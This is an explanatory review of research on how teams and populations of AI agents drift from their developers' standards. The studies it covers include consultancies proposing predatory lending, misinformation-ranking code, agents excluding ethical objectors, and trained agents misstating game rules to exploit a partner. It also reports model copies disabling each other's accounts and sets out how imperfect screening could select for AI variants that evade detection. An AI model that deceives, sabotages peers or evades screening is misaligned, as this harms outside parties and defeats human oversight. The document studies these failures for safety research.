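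The organization that answers the client consists of managers, specialists and interns. For example, a research director oversees other agents, a specialist analyses costs and an intern searches the web. In every round, each agent can email the agents on its contact list, and a communications director writes the proposal. For comparison, a single agent running on the same model receives the same request, along with a list of the consultants' roles and instructions to simulate their deliberations before writing. This makes role-playing alone less likely to explain any difference between the single agent and the organization.

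Seven AI models from different companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7. For the business score, they took the viewpoint of a sceptical client and used a rubric from consulting competitions. The ethics rubric has eight headings, such as discrimination, cruelty and personal freedom, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. A low ethics score therefore means that a proposal departs from Anthropic's own standards for Claude, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to measure ethics more broadly.

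The two software tasks need no graders because the researchers can run the finished program on new data. In each task, a project manager splits the work among coding agents, who must get another coder's approval for each piece. One team builds a program that recommends 50 news articles. False stories in the data have more views on average, so a program that maximizes views will recommend misinformation. The other team builds a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. In both tasks, no program can meet both the business target and the safety target.

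### Better for the client, worse by the developer's standards

Shen and colleagues' main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, with 15 runs of each consulting task and 50 of each software task. On average, organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. The difference was especially large for the bank, where the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the organization scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed a programme to improve customers' finances. The organization proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators.

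Across the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than AI organizations, nearly half the range of the 1–7 scale. Part of this gap comes from refusals, which score very high on ethics and are more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

AI graders might also reward cautious wording. As a check, people rated 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without knowing whether a single agent or an organization had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organizations 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The human ratings confirm the gap, though it is somewhat smaller. Only one person rated each proposal, so it is unclear how closely two raters would have agreed.

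### How the ethical constraint got lost

Shen and colleagues looked for explanations in the agents' messages and reasoning, and found that dividing up a task narrowed what each agent considered. Consultants with broad roles raised concerns, while those who searched the web or projected revenue did not consider who might be harmed. Coding agents tended to ignore constraints missing from their subtask descriptions. A single agent had to consider the whole problem, and it nearly always discussed the ethics.

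In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked each article by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

with the highest totals first. The program therefore favoured the articles it rated most likely to be false. Of its 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, and they had 4.1 million views. A single agent's program, which penalized suspect articles, recommended 20% misinformation and got 2.7 million views.

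This looks more like a mistake than a ruthless pursuit of views. In a later version of the task, the 50 most-viewed articles had about 4.3 million views, and 72% of those articles were misinformation. If the earlier data were similar, the faulty program recommended more misinformation than it needed to maximize views.

Agents that noticed a problem often failed to change the result. In the consultancies, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and left the senders out of later emails. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and sent their work to agents that were still participating, so the agent that wrote the proposal was less likely to refuse. Other agents added warnings or compliance paperwork to a questionable plan instead of rejecting it.

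Review did not solve the problem either. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it was consistent with their own. In one run of the news task, a coder asked for approval of a strategy that maximized misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. These observations show how a constraint can get lost, but not how much each failure contributed to the gap.

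### The gap depends on the model

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table shows the difference between an organization and a single agent on the 0–1 scale.

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
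| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The new model nearly closed the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organizations in the consulting and sepsis tasks, and the organizations' business advantage almost disappeared too. In the news task, ethics scores rose by about 0.21 for both, so the gap stayed the same.

OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap between single agents and organizations. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings. Organizations of GPT-5-mini did worse at business than single agents, partly because the agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. When the researchers graded GPT models by OpenAI's published standards, they found differences in only some of the consulting tasks. However, *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5 behaved differently in another kind of team. It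 fully carried out 22.5% of hazardous tasks when working alone and 61.2% when working under a more permissive agent.

Shen and colleagues compared 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and others without, and found that structure had only small effects and mattered less than the model. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that structure matters more than the model, because changing the order in which agents speak can produce very different outcomes. The two results are compatible, because outcomes depend less on who speaks first when agents exchange emails over several rounds, as the consultants did.

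### Attempts to close the gap

The introduction to Shen and colleagues' paper mentions experiments in which review by other agents failed to close the gap, but the paper does not report them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) does report such experiments. The group, which includes several of the same researchers, ran the two software tasks with five Claude models and teams of one manager and eight coders.

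In the sepsis task, 28 of 100 patients have sepsis, and the safety goal is to treat at least 95% of them, which means 27. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. An average budget of $1,000 per patient covers treating only 14 people and discharging the other 86, so even a perfect program has to miss half the cases or exceed the budget.

More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps between team and solo performance. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower as a team than alone, but its team was only 3 points behind on the news task. Sonnet 4.6 had gaps of about 1 point for sepsis and 14 for news. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of the same model working alone, or even from the same team's results on another task.

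The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team, adjusted for differences between models, and includes a single agent for comparison.

| Change | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommended articles that are not misinformation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Manager writes a safety document for everyone | +15.2 | +5.3 |
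| One coder becomes safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any file. Combining this role with the document worked most reliably. The combination did better than a single agent for sepsis and closed about two-thirds of the average gap for news. Review by other agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap either.

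Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. An AI model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Single agents did these things more often than teams. After the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage shrank by 84%, from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the advantage shrank by only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

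The 84% does not cleanly measure cause and effect, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing and fixing, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended. The safety document also improved sepsis results without making agents test more or discover more harm. It seems to have worked by making their decisions more cautious.

### How group size changes a preference

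Agents that all have the same role can also depart from their individual preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* using the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters and has no information about the wider population. After many encounters, the population usually settles on one word.

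The researchers used four models and eleven pairs of words with social connotations, such as "man" and "woman". All agents in a population ran on the same model. For every possible memory, the researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word, which let them simulate large populations without running the model each time. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, reports that the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

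OpenAI's GPT-4o had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", yet populations of 3 agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs, populations of 10 in 72%, populations of 100 in 98% and populations of 1,000 in virtually all. A few lucky matches can decide the result in a small population, but luck averages out as the population grows, so even a slight tendency in how agents respond to past encounters decides it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

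Some populations settled on the word their members had not initially preferred. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" before their first encounter, but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In the standard theory of the naming game, each agent has a fixed bias, and a population can only strengthen it. This reversal can happen because a model's choice also depends on its memory. A single agent with a mixed memory may already lean towards the other word, so the group may not be overriding a firm preference.

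De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, describe another way for a group to end up opposed to its members' preference. Their agents see everyone else's opinion and then state their own. Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is close to

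P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where β is the strength of conformity, h is the agent's own bias and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, and a large group that starts there ends with about 99% support for it. But if more than about 60% of the group starts with the second opinion, the group settles at about 97% support for the second. Each agent's bias is the same in both cases. With β at 2, this trap disappears once h exceeds about 0.27.

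De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs had values of β and h that make such a trap possible. Llama's reversal in the naming game did not require an initial majority for the disfavoured word.

Both studies call their results collective misalignment, but they compare a group with its own members, not with human values. Flint and colleagues say that the bias they measure is internal to a simple coordination task. They let any agent meet any other and did not mix models. When agents added short reasons for their choices, larger groups still developed stronger biases, but more testing is needed to establish whether preferences still reverse in that setting.

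### A disloyal part and a misaligned whole

None of these results resembles cancer, in which some cells multiply and harm the body. The agents in the naming game have biases but no opposing interests, because both agents in a pair always receive the same score and neither word scores higher than the other. A Llama agent that would have chosen "straight" for its first move loses nothing if the population settles on "gay".

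In Shen and colleagues' study, a disloyal part would be an agent that advanced its own goal while setting back the organization's common goal. With Opus 4.1, the organizations generally did better at business than single agents. The web searcher and the financial analyst did their jobs, and the client got a more profitable plan. The people harmed were outside the organization, such as the bank's borrowers. A tapeworm's cells likewise cooperate with each other while the whole worm harms its host. The organization was a misaligned whole, meaning that its parts worked together but the result departed from its developer's standards.

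Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives two overlapping reasons why a group can behave worse than its members. Contact with the group may change each agent's behaviour, or the group may be less aligned than the agents in it. An experimenter could partly separate these by showing the group's finished proposal to each agent privately, once with its memory of the discussion and once without. If agents reject the proposal both times, the organization probably combined their work badly. If they reject it only without the memory, the discussion probably changed their judgement.

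The tension between business and ethics is a trade-off, which Bourke distinguishes from a conflict, and does not in itself set agents against each other. A team could agree completely on how much safety to give up for profit and still choose differently from a single agent.

A more serious objection is that the agents may not have shared a goal. An organization can have one overall aim while each agent's instructions cover only its own subtask. A coding agent whose goal is to finish one module has nothing to gain from repairing another. In the version of Hamilton's rule for agents with goals, aB > C, the value a that this agent places on the rest of the system would be close to 0. Its failure to repair other modules would look like diffusion of responsibility, but would result from a difference in goals.

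Instructions that made every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system should have raised *a*, but they did not close the gap, which is evidence against this explanation. Giving one coder the responsibility worked better, at least for sepsis, which suggests that the teams mainly lacked a clear assignment of who should act. The evidence is not decisive, because an instruction does not necessarily change what an agent pursues.

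In some of their 90 consultancies, Shen and colleagues deliberately mixed ordinary agents with agents whose instructions encouraged them to ignore ethics, which is the closest their data come to internal conflict. For every mixed consultancy, some unmixed one did better on business or ethics and at least as well on the other. Conflict could explain this result, but mixed instructions could also make coordination harder without any agent working against another.

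### Whether excluding an objector is policing

The treatment of objectors somewhat resembles worker policing in honeybees. When consultants stop emailing an objector, they keep the work directed at the client's goal without an order from a manager. If this is policing, the kind of enforcement that holds a colony together can also protect a harmful group goal.

That general point is sound, because enforcement can support any goal a group has. But the comparison fails because policing takes away a selfish gain, and an objecting agent stood to gain nothing. It was applying standards that Anthropic had trained into every copy of the model. To the client, it was obstructing the job, but to the developer, it was doing what the other agents should have done.

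The consultants may also have dropped objectors only because the objectors contributed nothing usable. An agent looking for useful replies could exclude an objector without reacting to the objection. The way soybean plants treat unproductive root nodules may be a closer parallel.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding three kinds of consultant to otherwise identical organizations. The first objects to the plan but delivers its work on time, the second objects and delivers nothing, and the third delivers nothing because its search tool has failed. If the other agents drop the two that deliver nothing, they are selecting for usefulness. If they drop the two that object, including the one that delivers, they are reacting to dissent. The experimenter would also have to prevent exclusion in some organizations to see whether it affects the final proposal. Shen and colleagues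 observed exclusion, but their observations cannot establish why it happened or whether it affected the proposal.

### Telling conflict from poor coordination

Agents with the same goal can fail badly just because they do not combine what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

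A second experiment gave three copies of the same model incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some disabled the others' accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. This confirms that identical weights do not prevent actual conflict. Poor information made the conflict worse, and some copies agreed to a truce after learning what the others were trying to do. But their goals remained incompatible, since at most one copy could fully carry out its instructions.

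Agents with the same goal can still coordinate poorly when they have the relevant information. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams performed up to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The agents tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views, and did so more in larger teams. This tendency also made teams more resistant to a member that tried to mislead them.

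To find the cause of a team's failure, an experimenter would therefore have to vary information and goals separately.

| What the experimenter changes | If goals conflict | If coordination is poor | If the whole has the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every agent the same information | Agents still work against each other | Results often improve | Little change |
| Gives every agent the same goal | Conflict ends | Failures continue | Little change |
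| Makes one agent responsible for combining the work | Agents may resist | Results improve | The group reaches the wrong goal more efficiently |
| Makes the developer's standards part of the common goal | Conflict continues | Agents may still neglect the standards | Results improve |

Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments come close to some of these tests. In the sepsis task, the safety lead improved results mainly through more testing and repair, which suggests poor coordination. The safety document made decisions more cautious, which suggests that the ordinary teams had also given safety too little weight. In the news task, testing and repair explain little of the gap, so its cause is less clear. The changes to the teams didn't alter the agents' rewards or give them opposing goals, so a hidden difference in goals remains possible. A more direct test would reward coders for their own modules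 in some teams and for the finished system in others, while keeping the model, information and division of work the same.

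## AI agents rewarded separately: free-riding and sanctions

A coding agent that earns a reward for its own module, regardless of how the finished program turns out, resembles a cell that can multiply inside a body. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI models, makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If developers reward each agent for its own result while the group's result depends on everyone, training can strengthen behaviour that benefits one agent and harms the group. The agents have no offspring, but this kind of training is the closest that teams of AI agents come to within-group selection.

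### Four agents and a shared pot

Economists study such situations with the public goods game. Suppose each of four agents has 1 unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The pot doubles, and all four agents share it equally, including any that put nothing in. A contributor therefore gets back half of the unit it put in.

| Other agents that contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
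| Agent's payoff if it contributes | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Agent's payoff if it keeps its unit | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Group's total if it contributes | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Group's total if it keeps its unit | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

An agent always gets 0.5 more by keeping its unit, but this leaves the group with 1 less. This is the same tension as in the two groups of ten.

Contributing is worthwhile for an agent with goals when aB > C, a version of Hamilton's rule in which a is the value the agent's goal places on the others' success, B is their total gain and C is the agent's net loss. In a group of four where each contributed unit is doubled and shared equally, an agent that contributes one unit loses 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 between them, so a has to exceed one third. In a group of 64 with the same doubling, a contributor gets back only about 0.03 of its unit, and a has to exceed 0.49.

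### Who earned the reward

A developer can remove the conflict by rewarding every agent with the group's total. Contributing then raises an agent's reward by 1, but the reward also depends on what the other agents do. If the other three decide by tossing coins, their choices typically move the total up or down by about 0.9. In a group of 64, the figure is about 4, while the agent's own choice still makes a difference of only 1, so the agent needs many more rounds to learn that contributing raises its reward. Working out how much each agent's actions added to a shared result is called the credit-assignment problem. An agent that adds nothing still gets the same reward as the rest, and researchers call it a lazy agent.

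Individual rewards make it clear who earned what, but they also restore each agent's incentive to keep a unit of resource instead of contributing it to the group. They can also reward an agent for harming its teammates, just as a hen in a shared cage can become the best layer by injuring the others.

One compromise is to reward each agent with the group's total minus what the total would have been if that agent had kept its unit. A contributor then earns 1 and a keeper 0, whatever the others do. This difference is easy to calculate in a simple game, but for a team that writes software, the developer would have to repeat the work without the agent or estimate the result.

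### Lazy agents that gain nothing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied laziness in a team of two language-model agents that take turns on a mathematics problem. One plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both run on the same weights with different instructions. They are rewarded only for the final answer, and every turn gets equal credit.

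After training, the second agent often sent blank messages or repeated what the planner had said. To measure its influence, the researchers hid one message from the model and checked how much this changed its predictions for the next message. The second agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. The team of agents solved 75.0% of the problems in a standard test before training and 74.4% after.

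Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training method, which divides the learning signal from each dialogue by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a six-turn dialogue both reach the right answer, each turn counts for a half in the first and a sixth in the second. Training therefore favours short dialogues, and dialogues with a lazy agent tend to be short. They also say that short dialogues get a lighter penalty when the answer is wrong. This seems mistaken, because the same division makes the penalty on each turn heavier in a short dialogue, so the explanation works only for dialogues that reach the right answer.

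Removing the division helped but was not enough, so the researchers also rewarded messages that influenced the next step and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work when a fresh start would help. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the original team averaged 52.0% on seven mathematics tests, a single trained agent 55.1%, and the repaired team 58.4%.

This lazy agent was not a cheat in the biologists' sense, because it got exactly the same reward as its partner and gained nothing by doing less. The team had a coordination problem that its training had made worse.

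The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a failure in which a coordinating agent's reward differed from the team's goal. The agent earned a bonus for running subagents in parallel, so it started subagents that did no useful work. The developers of the Kimi models reduced this by adding a reward for finished subtasks.

### Payoffs described in a prompt

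Most experiments on language models in social dilemmas involve no training. Researchers describe a game in the prompt and record what the model chooses.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing what each had contributed. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The prompt did not tell the agents what to aim for. The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment on people, and counted anyone who contributed 5 tokens or fewer as a free-rider.

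| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Close to 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

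The last four rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The paper concludes that such models tend to free-ride, but o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from a single run each.

The experiment also cannot show that sanctions caused the high contributions, because the agents chose their own group and those inclined to contribute may have preferred the one with sanctions. The models rarely punished anyone. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model rewarded more often than it punished.

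*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compares a similar four-player, ten-round game with and without punishment, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. These models are small and fairly old, but the result shows that sanctions, like honeybee policing, depend on identifying the right targets.

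Punishing also has to leave the punisher better off than not punishing. In the four-agent example, a member could give up 0.2 to take 0.6 from an agent that kept its unit, which would make keeping the unit worse than contributing it. But each member would do better to leave the punishing to someone else, as with insects when policing is a burden to the individual, and agents with unrelated goals have nothing like relatedness to make up for the loss.

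*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared arrangements that do not depend on such generosity. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas and told each to maximize its own points. In a single round with no special arrangement, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. The table shows the average payoff under each arrangement, on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

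| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for agents that delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what each agent does | 80% |

A contract changes which choice earns more. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If both players agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the partner does. In theory, all the arrangements except the simpler version of reputation can sustain full cooperation among rational players, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used each arrangement. More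 detailed records of past behaviour made reputation less effective.

All these experiments are limited because the payoffs exist only in the prompt, and earning more tokens does not make a model more likely to act the same way next time, as reproduction or training would. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximize their own points, defecting in a single round correctly followed the instruction. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, average contributions ranged from 5 to 19 tokens. The results help predict what agents will do when users with rival interests instruct them, but they are not evidence that competition has made the agents selfish.

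### Rewards that changed the agents

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used the payoffs from three two-player games to train language models. In one game, the players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and the players have to talk to find out who values the coins more. They then claim coins at the same time, and if the claims total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims. If the player who values the coins more always gets all of them, the average payoff per player is 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and the average is 27.5.

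| What training rewarded | Average payoff with its own kind | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| The agent's own payoff, adjusted for reciprocity | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on individual payoffs made the agents greedy in all three games and in every model family tested. Training on a shared reward produced almost perfect cooperation, but these agents had no defence against a greedy partner. The third method strengthens actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well lately, and weakens them if it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with cooperators and stop when a partner took advantage of them, although two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

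New agents trained against a fixed reciprocal partner learned to cooperate. Agents trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules that decided who valued the coins more.

These experiments are small, but the payoffs did shape the agents here, and the result matches the theoretical prediction for within-group selection. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that more training should use games like these, because a shared reward removes the tension that makes cooperation difficult.

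Competition for reward can also harm people who are not competing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models on the messages that simulated customers, voters or social media users preferred to a rival message. Measures of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. For example, false claims in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the same model's social media posts but fell in the other model's. This harm falls on the audience, as it fell on the bank's borrowers in Shen and colleagues' consultancies, so it is not a conflict between an agent and its own group.

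### Larger groups and scarce resources

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to write game strategies as computer programs, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. One game lasts 20 rounds and doubles the pot, as in the four-agent example. In another, agents harvest a shared stock that recovers only if they take little.

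| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled pot: users with public-spirited instructions | 40% | 11% |
| Doubled pot: share of the possible gain | 65% | 4% |
| Shared stock: share of the possible gain | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection helped in the small groups, because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators by chance. Chance cannot fully explain the result with the doubled pot. A group's average payoff in that game is 1 + p, where p is the share that contributes, and a contributor gets 1 less than a keeper in the same group. By the rule from the two groups of ten, cooperation spreads only if more than half of the variation lies between groups (F above 0.5), but random groups of four have an F of 0.25. The programs probably cooperated more than this rule predicts because many of them contributed only while others did, which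 makes a fully cooperative group much more productive than a mixed one.

Scarcity makes coordination harder even without a public good. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. When there was room for fewer than about half, groups of varied agents that adapted to their results overloaded the resource more often than simple agents that decided at random. But the simple agents were designed to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, which gave them information the others lacked.

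Johnson also reports that some agents won 84% of the time while a resource with room for one was overloaded in 92% of rounds. An agent scored a point for staying out of an overload, so most of these wins must have come from not using the resource. The language models did not learn; only a separate setting for how far each agent followed its model's prediction could change.

### A higher level that sets the incentives

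Sanctions and contracts rely on agents to restrain each other. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a higher-level agent could instead control the incentives and information of the agents below it, an idea modelled on major transitions. Developing mammals, for instance, produce more cells than they need and keep those that form suitable connections. The paper is mainly about how AI systems could keep generating new data to learn from, but the proposal also applies to conflict.

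Some dilemmas persist because no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, although all would gain by changing together. A higher-level agent could give every member the same choice at once and make cooperation the better option. In the four-agent game, a charge of 0.6 for keeping the unit would be enough, since keeping it would then earn an agent 0.1 less than contributing it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite earlier systems in which one learning agent set incentives for a group of selfish ones, including a simulated economy where the agent set taxes.

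Some of these remedies work in the same way as a biological mechanism, and others do so only in part.

| Remedy | Closest biological mechanism | How alike they are |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | High relatedness | Close: the same outcome is best for every member |
| Reciprocity between partners | Soybeans that cut off unproductive bacteria | Close: the partner that responds to cheating benefits directly |
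| Punishment by other agents | Worker policing | Close only if it falls on those who hold back |
| Contracts | Worker policing | Partial: both remove the gain from selfishness, but agents accept a contract in advance |
| Reputation and mediators | None of the cases described here | |
| Higher-level controller | Honeybee workers' control of the larvae's diet | Partial: both decide what options a member has, but the workers are themselves members of the colony |

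A controller has its own goal, which comes from its developer. Selection between bodies, or between insect colonies, favoured controls that helped the body or colony reproduce. Nothing similar ensures that an AI controller's incentives benefit the group it manages, or anyone else.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also point out that more intelligent parts are more useful but harder to control. In past transitions the parts often became simpler. Mitochondria came to depend on genes in the nucleus, and some insect castes evolved smaller brains. Developers want capable subagents, so they are unlikely to simplify them. A capable subagent may learn to mislead its controller, as the trained agents misled GPT-OSS-120B about the rules of their game.

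## AI systems and organizations that copy themselves

The agents trained on game payoffs changed, but they left no offspring. If AI systems instead copied themselves with variations, and some variations affected how many copies a system left, they would form a Darwinian population. The biological account of conflict would then apply to them directly, without substituting goals for offspring.

Some research systems already reproduce in a limited way. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. Versions that do well can become parents of later ones. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such work, describes how at first only the agents could evolve, then also their tasks and feedback, and in some recent work the rules of evolution.

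### Breeders and ecosystems

Eörs Szathmáry, who wrote the 1995 book on major transitions with John Maynard Smith, has warned about AI systems that can evolve. In April 2026 he, the virus researcher Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. The term refers to AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, such systems may soon emerge from current trends, including automated searches for better prompts and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

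In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Tierra is a small ecosystem of simple programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of parasites and arms races, though always in isolation from the outside world.

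An evolving system would not need high intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. According to the release, any imperfect control over reproduction selects for the ability to escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

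A calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose a screening program deletes 99% of the ordinary copies of an AI system in each round, but only 50% of the copies of a variant that is harder to detect. The survivors then copy themselves until they have replaced the deleted copies. The ratio of the variant to the ordinary type rises fiftyfold per round, so a variant that starts as one copy in a million makes up 11% of the population after three rounds and 86% after four. If the screening deleted only 60% of ordinary copies and still deleted 50% of the variant, the variant would need about 62 rounds to reach half the population. However, strict screening may destroy every copy before an evasive variant appears.

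AI could evolve faster than organisms, because it could pass on what it has learned and design improvements instead of waiting for useful mutations. A language model might identify an ability it lacks, then find and add the code for it. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare how fast lineages adapt. When learning is effective enough, lineages adapt slowest by selection alone, faster if individuals also pass on what they learn, and fastest if individuals also generate variants of themselves and keep the best.

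Each individual in the model takes one of two actions. One action succeeds with probability p and the other succeeds the rest of the time, and individuals that choose wrongly leave no offspring. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage grows fastest in the long run if a share p of its members takes the first action. If the share is f instead, the lineage's growth (on a logarithmic scale) falls short by

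p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

With p at 0.8 and f at 0.5, the shortfall is 0.19, which means about 18% less growth per generation. If the agents judge their variants by a faulty test on which 0.5 scores highest, then the more variants they try, the faster they settle at 0.5. Their test scores improve, but the shortfall remains. A breeder scenario can go wrong in this way even if no system escapes. Lo and Zhao add that natural selection can eventually correct the error, but in their model the correct behaviour is whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, which may not be what developers want either.

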